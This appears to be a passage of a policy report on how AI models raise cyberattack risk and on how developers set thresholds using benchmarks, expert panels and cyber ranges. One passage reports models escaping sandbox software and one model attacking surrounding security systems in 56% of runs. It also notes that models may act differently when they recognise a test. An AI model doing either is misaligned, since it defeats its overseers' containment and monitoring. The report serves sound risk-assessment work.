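WannaCry also shows how easily exploits pass from one group to another. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, but by most accounts the exploit that spread it came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit a month earlier. Because an exploit is code, people can run it without having the skill to write it.

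Withdrawing a model doesn't take back the exploits it has already written, which weakens one reason for worrying less about misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw a model once people clearly misuse it.

The argument is also strong for skilled attackers. Intelligence agencies and experienced criminal groups already know how to hide, keep access and pick targets, so they could use a steady supply of zero-days from a model without further help.

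Cheap exploits could also make stealth less necessary. Suppose an exploit costs $500,000 and becomes useless once defenders discover it. An attacker who works carefully enough to cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 10% per operation saves an average of $200,000 each time. If a model brings the cost of an exploit down to $5,000, the same care saves only $2,000. Attackers would still need stealth to spy on a network for months or to avoid arrest, but they would have less reason to protect their exploits.

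A model acting on its own initiative might need even less. An AI agent inside its developer's network already has computing power and some access, so it could lack little besides a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether models can break out of software similar to what the company uses internally to confine programs. Astra succeeded in 10 of 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. OpenAI says it has further layers of containment beyond this software.

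Even here, the hazard depends partly on more than the ability to exploit flaws. OpenAI's framework describes the danger of a model bypassing safeguards as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a model that can break out may not try to. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards. Astra never did, although OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

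### What else a cyber force needs

Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, takes a very different view of what limits attackers. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), he examines why states struggle to build a military cyber force, although more than 40 have set up some kind of command. He argues that a force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an effective organisation, and he considers people the most important of the five.

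Smeets says the people a force needs include specialists who find flaws and write code, but also operators, testers, system administrators, linguists, lawyers, and analysts who understand the target. He divides infrastructure into the servers and accounts used to run an operation, which a force may have to abandon if defenders discover them, and the longer-lasting systems used to prepare, such as replicas of targets for testing and training.

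Smeets also thinks that zero-days get too much attention, since many operations succeed with flaws that are already public. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that states don't commonly rely on zero-days, because persistence and focus will get them into most large corporate networks without one.

NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, supports Smeets's argument because much of what made it so damaging was the work beyond the exploit itself. It used the same leaked exploit as WannaCry, but it also stole passwords from the machines it infected, which let it reach computers whose owners had installed the patch. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, broke into the company behind a Ukrainian accounting program and released the malware through the program's updates. The White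 House put the damage at about $10 billion. The Forum offers NotPetya as a precedent for developers to study when they imagine worst cases.

### Which attackers lack exploits

The two positions are easier to reconcile if different attackers are short of different resources. Suppose every operation takes one exploit, one team and one set of infrastructure. The number of operations a group can run in a year then equals the smallest of its three supplies. The figures in this table are invented.

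| Group | Exploits | Teams | Infrastructure | Operations now | Operations with unlimited exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced intelligence agency | 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| New military cyber command | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Criminal gang using published flaws | 30 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Unlimited exploits would let the agency run two and a half times as many operations but wouldn't help the others. Most of the commands Smeets describes resemble the second group, and the attackers Britain's NCSC saw trying leaked passwords in late 2026 resemble the third. Public evidence about the first group is scarcer because successful agencies don't disclose what they are short of.

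The table probably understates how much a model would help. A model that finds flaws and writes exploits also does the work of some of the staff, so there would be more teams as well. Smeets also writes about states that want a controlled effect on a chosen target at a particular time. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can do without many of the analysts, linguists and lawyers.

The exploit argument is therefore most convincing for two kinds of attacker: skilled groups that already have everything else they need, and reckless attackers who want to spread damage widely. Companies' thresholds mostly concern neither kind, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks focus on people with little skill. They generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain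 less from AI tools at first and pay more attention to international norms.

A model meets Amazon's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person, perhaps with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find and exploit valuable new flaws. That person would have powerful exploits but might lack the people and infrastructure to run an operation. The threshold still has a purpose, because they could release a worm or sell the exploits to a more capable group, but the harm depends on one of those things happening. OpenAI's Critical exploit route avoids this problem because it doesn't mention a user.

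Defenders can also use a model that finds flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla classified 81 of them as high severity and has begun to release fixes. If defenders get such models first and act quickly, attackers could have fewer flaws to exploit. But a fix protects only those who install it. The WannaCry worm used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

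Meta is the only one of the six companies whose threshold for exploits includes this race. It counts zero-days only if the model can exploit them before defenders find and patch them. Meta's wording is closer to the actual harm than OpenAI's, but it is harder to test, because a laboratory can measure how quickly a model writes an exploit and not how quickly everyone else will install the patch.

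## The case for expert judgment where tests give no score

Nobody can measure in advance how quickly companies will install a patch, but someone who has spent years cleaning up after break-ins can make a reasonable estimate. The same person can also estimate whether a gang would get caught, or whether it would bother with a new tool at all. The case for expert judgment is that developers should use these estimates wherever they have no score. A developer that leaves the unscored parts of an attack out of its assessment is in effect estimating that the model makes no difference to them.

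### Red-teaming, panels and committees

In open-ended red-teaming, the developer gives a specialist a version of the model that rarely refuses, some tools and a broad aim, such as finding out how far the model could help someone break into a company. The specialist decides what to try, follows up anything surprising and changes approach when the model gets stuck. The write-up covers what the model managed, how much help it needed and what stopped it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, unlike benchmarks, these exercises depend on the specialists' creativity and can reveal unexpected behaviour.

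A flag gives much less information than a specialist's assessment. Suppose a model works out nearly all of an attack and then mistypes a file name. It scores zero on a CTF, but a specialist would see that any user could fix the mistake in a minute. Specialists can also give a success less weight. When GPT-6 Astra escaped a browser's sandbox, for example, OpenAI's experts noticed that the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version.

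In structured elicitation, several experts give numerical estimates. The practice grew out of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In one modern version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert studies the same material and privately makes an estimate. The experts then discuss each other's figures and reasons, sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, but they aren't pressed to agree. Each expert privately revises the estimate, and the organizers combine the results mathematically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. For cyber hazard, a panel can estimate something that capture-the-flag tests don't measure, such as the chance that a real gang would succeed against a real company.

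A committee can consider all the evidence together. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report with a model's test results and any observations that affect how to read them, so it can discount a score if the model may have seen the solutions in training. The Forum regards this kind of cumulative assessment as current best practice, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough. For now, each committee has to decide that itself.

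### An experiment with five puzzles

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to turn CTF results into a probability. In their scenario, a criminal gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its network and installs malware to steal data or money. The researchers asked experts about only one step, developing and deploying the malware. They told the experts that a gang without AI succeeds at this step 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

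The experts then read descriptions of five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the gang's chance of success using a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

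The researchers invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, laboratories and governments, and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups, and their final estimates were as follows.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
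| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues put the gang's chance at 30 to 35% with the models of the time and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The second range is wide mainly because the groups disagreed about what a CTF shows. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle because its problems are connected, and that using a model well is a rare skill.

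The experts also commented on things the puzzles don't score. One member of Group A thought that a model able to solve the 42-minute puzzle could help a gang find zero-days but wouldn't help it get past detection software. Another expected that if a model could solve only the easiest puzzle, its malware would be easy to detect.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTFs won't help, because the uncertainty may come more from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world than from a lack of measurements. They recommend trials that compare people working with and without AI, combinations of tests with unrelated weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about a test. Their conclusion about CTFs seems right for the disagreement they found, since both groups knew exactly which puzzles the model could solve. But a panel of five can't show how a larger one would divide,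 and some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had pushed their estimates up.

### From one step to a whole attack

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, another team led by the research organisation SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. It used four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

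The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps. The team asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, so the steps need not be independent.

Suppose a gang has to get a phishing email opened, build a working malicious tool, reach the servers that hold the valuable data, and copy the data out before anyone notices. If the chances of success at each step are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, their product is about 0.11. CTFs give some evidence about the second step but none about the last.

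| Case | Email | Tool (tested) | Servers | Copying out (untested) | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Model improves the tool | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13% |
| Tool always works | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Model doubles the last chance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22% |

Improving a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the total probability by at most 1/p. Here, a perfect tool would raise the total by only a quarter, while a perfect last step would more than triple it. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the last step, which no test measures. If experts put that step's probability anywhere between 0.15 and 0.6, the total lies between 5% and 22%, however precisely the developer has measured the second step.

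This is a good reason both to ask experts about the last step and to distrust the total. The total can also be wrong if the experts overlook a route. If the gang has two independent ways of copying out the data, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, and the whole attack succeeds 18% of the time.

The real study had the same difficulty. It tied every estimate to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Neither tests the ability to trick people, so the team assumed that benchmark results were still some guide to steps that require it. The team sometimes left out the step of evading defences, or treated it as certain to succeed, because the experts had already allowed for detection when estimating other steps. This avoids counting detection twice but makes it hard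 to see how much of the danger depends on staying hidden.

### How far the ransomware panel agreed

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to answer questions about a ransomware attack on a small business. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, led a discussion between the two rounds. With 50 sets of estimates per expert, the process took weeks or months.

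The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, but a quantity has no ceiling, and a high upper guess pulls up the average. The team computed the mean of each quantity from its lowest possible value a, most likely value m and highest possible value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

An expert who thinks 20 attacks a year is most likely, but can imagine anything from 10 to 90, ends up with a mean of 30. When the team combined all the factors, the mean harm was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few very high outcomes had a large effect on the headline figure.

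The experts also varied in how well they allowed for their own uncertainty. Those further from the group's average tended to give wider ranges, but the correlation, 0.38 on average, ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were hardly less sure of themselves than anyone else. The team acknowledges that an outlier may still be right. Other answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated that attackers using AI would score a third of the figure given for attackers without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

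To cover all nine of its scenarios, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's. Simulated experts are cheap and can repeat the exercise whenever a benchmark changes, but because one model produces all five, they probably share most of its errors.

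The team found that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The evidence supports its modest reason for publishing them, which is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

### Combining experts with other evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining expert opinion with test scores, red-team findings and records of real attacks in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and each link specifies how one variable affects another. In a network for phishing, the quality of AI-written messages might affect the share of victims who respond. New evidence about one variable is used to update the probabilities of the others.

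Analysts can include expert opinion by treating it as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of attempts succeed, and the analysts count this as 10 observations, or 3 successes in 10. If they then record 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 50%. If they had counted the opinion as 100 observations, the estimate would be 42 in 120, or 35%, so their choice of weight matters as much here as the expert's opinion.

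The white paper describes how to build such a network and lists evidence that could inform one for phishing, but it doesn't propose a definitive threshold. Its most practical idea is to vary one variable at a time and see which affects the result most. In the four-step example, this would lead the developer to test the last step.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts often disagree, security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and someone has to keep the network up to date. They suggest testing the network as well as asking experts whether it looks right, since they don't think expert review is enough. One such test is to give the network only the evidence available before a known AI-assisted campaign and see whether it would have predicted the campaign. Even a network that passes can't be used to decide how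 much risk is intolerable, which they consider a question for society.

### Judgment inside measured thresholds

A supporter of expert judgment can also point out that thresholds already rely on it. Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift", and OpenAI's High level to "reasonably hardened targets". Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for using qualifiers such as these, and "significant", without defining them. They worry that, as models improve, people will read these words differently and the thresholds will shift.

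Suppose a trial finds that 8% of novices can complete a simulated break-in without AI, and 12% can with it. The difference is only four percentage points, but it means 50% more novices succeed. A company could call this significant or not without misreporting the result. Statisticians use the word differently, to mean that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, and in a large enough trial a trivial difference can meet that standard.

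Some companies have put numbers in their thresholds. One part of Magic's threshold is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-days. This is clearer than "meaningful", but someone still has to estimate what finding a zero-day costs without the model. Another part is vaguer, referring to a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The sample threshold that Jackson and colleagues propose has the same problem. It includes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat landscape, and they admit that it keeps some of the flaws they criticise.

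A panel could reduce the problem by defining "significant" before anyone sees the results, for instance by deciding how large an increase in successful novices would count. Its members would still use their judgment, but outsiders could see the definition and hold the company to it. This would also provide some of the advance notice that makes a measurable threshold attractive in law.

### The record of expert forecasts

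Experts may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers doesn't correct that. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, found in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress. Forecasts of cyber ability have also been too low. Jackson and colleagues point to a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson. In that model, AI matched human experts at phishing, with 30% of recipients clicking, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. By 2024, Heiding and colleagues had tested a system designed to automate both the research on targets and the emails. It got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as the human experts in the test, compared with 12% for traditional phishing.

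Even if experts underestimate what models can do, they may not underestimate cyber risk as a whole, because they could also overestimate how quickly criminals will use the models. The two errors would partly cancel out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that criminals had been slow to take up AI-written phishing even though it was cheap and easy to use. If a panel estimates model ability and criminal adoption separately and publishes both estimates with a date, others at least have a chance to find out which one was wrong.

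### Who chooses the judges

A developer that appoints its own judges has a conflict of interest. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can reappoint them. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. Members may therefore have to advise the people who decide whether to reappoint them to delay a product. A committee of the company's board can review the decision, the board can reverse it, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

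Outside experts would be more independent, but the framework lets the group decide whether to consult them, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. The named participants in the 2025 pilot included Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who had criticised benchmarks as a guide to real-world risk, and Omer Nevo of the testing company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Swanda and Nevo later co-wrote the ransomware study. This overlap is not improper, but an outside panel would probably include people with published positions or commercial interests, which it should disclose.

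Secrecy makes expert judgments harder to check. An expert's reasons for thinking an attack feasible may be useful to an attacker, and OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes. But Murray and colleagues published every estimate anonymously, with many of the experts' reasons, so readers can see how the experts disagreed on each puzzle. A company could do the same and remove only the technical details that would help an attacker. It could also let an outside panel see the full evidence and publish its own estimates.

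### Whether another panel would agree

A benchmark gives roughly the same result when someone else runs it with the same settings, but red-teaming results vary because specialists try different things. A specialist who finds nothing may have missed the right approach. OpenAI suggests judging some of its safeguards by how often red-teamers succeed relative to the resources they use. Similarly, recording a specialist's hours, tools and experience would make it easier to interpret a failure to get dangerous help from a model.

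Panels have the same weakness. In the pilot, one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after a five-minute discussion. For the hardest puzzle, Group A's average was 72% and Group B's was 38%, so with a 50% threshold, a company's result would have depended on which group it asked. The members of each group had also talked to one another, so their five answers are closer to two independent opinions.

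Averaging all five estimates gives 58%, at least 12 percentage points from any individual estimate. A developer would learn more by running several panels separately and reporting each result. If the developer follows OpenAI's practice of adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, Group A's estimate would be enough to trigger them, even if Group B was right.

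## Whether test scores predict success in whole operations

In Murray and colleagues' study, two groups of experts read the same five puzzles and disagreed about what solving them would show. Since 2025, several teams have looked for direct evidence by giving AI models both puzzles and tasks closer to a whole attack, on real software, simulated company networks and, in one case, a working university network.

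### GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor

In OpenAI's own tests, operational skill seems to have improved without a gain in CTF scores. According to the system card, GPT-5.3-Codex tied with GPT-5.2-Codex on CTFs and clearly beat it only on the cyber range, by 80% to 53%.

OpenAI published different CTF results in the system card and the launch post on the same day. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), reports scores of 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for the old one, but doesn't define the challenges or the scoring. The system card counts the best of 12 attempts, whereas the launch post may report the average success rate per attempt.

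Suppose neither model can solve 20 of 100 puzzles. If the old model solves each of the other 80 on 84% of attempts and the new one on 97%, their averages are 67% and 78%. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, both models solve all 80 and get the same score. In that case, GPT-5.3-Codex became more reliable on puzzles its predecessor could already solve, but the card's scoring doesn't show this gain. The launch figures may instead include easier puzzles, since the card covers only the professional ones.

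The range result is also less clear than the percentages suggest. OpenAI had added four scenarios to the range since testing GPT-5.2-Codex in December.

| Model | Passed, of the 11 older scenarios | Passed, of the 4 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | No result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. If the two models were equally good and each of those six results were down to chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five that GPT-5.3-Codex gained.

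The stronger evidence for a gain is how GPT-5.3-Codex passed one of the new scenarios. In a reverse-engineering CTF, the designers decide which problem is worth solving and tell the player which program to take apart. In this scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it elsewhere on the network, work out its flaw and use the flaw against the server. Earlier models managed this only when the testers gave them key technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

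GPT-5.2 Thinking had passed the fewest of OpenAI's older scenarios, but it scored 100% on network-attack challenges from another company, Irregular, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%. Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, which may explain the reversal.

### Puzzles and published flaws

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a paper from a company that sells specialised security models, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) write that CVE-Bench showed performance falling by a factor of 3.5 to 6 between CTFs and real flaws. CVE-Bench's designers make a narrower claim.

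Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested three GPT-4o agents on the 40 flaws in *CVE-Bench*, allowing five attempts at each. Cy-Agent, which Zhang and colleagues had built for Cybench, exploited 2.5% of the flaws even with a description of them. The best agent exploited 13% without a description and 25% with one, according to the results section, though the introduction gives 13% as the figure with a description.

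With Cy-Agent, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's puzzles on a single attempt, five times its success rate on the real flaws in CVE-Bench. The drop is mostly due to Cy-Agent, because with other agent software the same model did at least as well on real flaws as it had on puzzles. Zhu and colleagues explain that Cy-Agent suits tasks with a clear target, whereas CVE-Bench requires a lot of exploring.

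*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tested four open models with the same simple agent on 200 university-level CTFs, 33 penetration tests (simulated break-ins like those companies commission) and CVE-Bench. The table gives success rates per attempt.

| Model | CTFs | Penetration tests | CVE-Bench, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30% | 53% | 18% |
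| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 13% | 15% |

The largest drop from CTFs to real flaws is a factor of 1.7, and Qwen's rate doesn't drop. The drop depends on how hard the two sets are, so a ratio from one pair of benchmarks may not hold for other pairs.

CTF scores partly predicted how the models ranked on penetration tests. Kimi came first on every test, but DeepSeek and Qwen had identical CTF scores, and DeepSeek succeeded at penetration tests two and a half times as often as Qwen.

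That gap shrank to one test when Fan and colleagues changed the agent. Their system, CyberEvolver, diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites the agent's instructions and tools before the next. With 16 ordinary attempts per target, Qwen passed 24% of the penetration tests and DeepSeek 52%. With up to 16 attempts under CyberEvolver, Qwen passed 64% and DeepSeek 61%. The CTF tie may therefore have been a better guide to what the two models could do with a good agent than the first round of penetration tests was.

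### A live network

The most realistic comparison took place on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals to look for flaws in the network for about ten hours each, and gave several AI agents the same task. They scored each flaw on its severity and on how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. They also ran some of the agents on Cybench.

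| Agent | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, software in which a supervising model assigns work to many subordinate agents and checks their findings. GPT-5 solved about one more Cybench puzzle with ARTEMIS, a gain the team attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS nearly tripled GPT-5's score. Sonnet 4, also using ARTEMIS, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on that network despite scoring lower on Cybench.

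A second version of ARTEMIS, using models from several companies, scored 95.2 and came second overall. It reported nine valid flaws, and the human testers reported between 3 and 13 each. Dahiya and colleagues compared the agent's nine with 49 for human testers, but 49 is the combined total for all ten people, counting each flaw once.

Lin and colleagues then investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that people found. They gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength about four of these flaws, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it was limited by its ability to recognise promising weaknesses, since it could exploit them once it knew where to look. A strong hint makes a real network more like a CTF, because the player no longer has to search for the problem. The experiment is some of the best evidence that agents in 2025 were better at solving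 puzzles than at the other work an operation requires.

The study gave each version of an agent only one scored run, and its sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The scoring also rewarded finding flaws, which is not the same as carrying out an operation. The best human testers tended to use a successful break-in to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and moved on.

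Incalmo, the software that succeeded on 37 of MHBench's 40 emulated networks, did poorly on a real one. Singer, Lucas and colleagues designed it so that the language model only plans (*Incalmo*, 2025). The model picks a broad task, such as scanning part of the network, and specialised agents carry it out. Successful attacks on the emulated networks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15, and even a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing, which they blame on its rigid plan of tasks.

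### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models can sustain a long attack. The model must move through a simulated company network of about 20 machines and take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), in which the model earns partial credit at nine milestones.

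Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs. No model had solved a CTF at that level before April 2025.

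AISI reported that by May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

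With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the difference could be due to chance. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, the newer one would still finish it at least three more times about one time in eight. The result on Cooling Tower is some further evidence of a real improvement.

Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If any failure ended a 32-step attack, a model that succeeded at each step about 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attacks, and one that succeeded about 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models. This calculation is too simple for a real range, where a model can retry a step or find another route, but it does suggest why models with similar puzzle scores can get very different results on operations.

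AISI reported an extreme case of this on December 1, 2026. GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, never solved it. Sol and GPT-6 Astra had been far closer on Irregular's short, self-contained challenges, where Sol averaged 94% in network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both.

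Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The two reports may describe different runs.

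AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. So better reliability at familiar steps probably doesn't explain the whole jump.

AISI also listed reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines more easily than intended. The models also had to gain control of only one part of the network. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

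### Real products with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber's challenges are closer to real systems than a range is, but they cover less of an operation. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a hidden flag still shows whether the model succeeded, so in that respect each challenge resembles a CTF played on a real phone or database.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, which means that Astra left 140 unsolved, or 62%.

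| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular has to estimate the difficulty of each challenge beforehand, because nobody knows what flaws the product contains. Below the Elite level, the estimates were not very accurate. Sol did about equally well on all three bands, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular therefore advises judging a model's ability by its results on the whole suite, and it adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing how models did.

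The products also change. A challenge gets easier once someone publishes the flaw and harder once the manufacturer fixes it, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the suite at the same time. A 38% score from September 2026 can't serve as a permanent benchmark the way 38% on a fixed set of puzzles could.

### The RAND study

People using AI may do much worse than the AI does alone. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, follows up an earlier trial in which people had eight hours to solve CTFs with chatbots from August 2025. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder puzzles.

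Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, using the Claude 4.6 models. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human did little besides deal with stuck processes.

A reassuring result can quickly go out of date. A developer that had relied on the first trial to show that AI couldn't help novices with hard puzzles would have been wrong by April 2026. The second experiment used both better models and agents that act on their own, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also didn't involve novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible for puzzles like these but doesn't show that a novice could run a whole operation.

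### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of it, so that their scores no longer show how much better one is than another. A common statistical model of test results makes the chance of solving a task depend on the gap between ability a and difficulty d:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

When a model's ability equals a puzzle's difficulty, its chance of solving the puzzle is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. When its ability is already four units above the difficulty, another unit raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 40 puzzles that easy, the second gain adds less than half a solved puzzle on average, too little for the test to show, even though the model's ability rose by the same amount.

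Scores on cyber tests have risen quickly. The top score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the length of task they could handle, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

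Evaluators can still use a saturated test to compare smaller models or to detect when a model has got worse, and a failure on it remains informative.

Contamination means that a model has seen the solutions, usually in its training data. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the puzzles and solves a share s of the rest by working them out. Its score is then

m + (1 − m) × s

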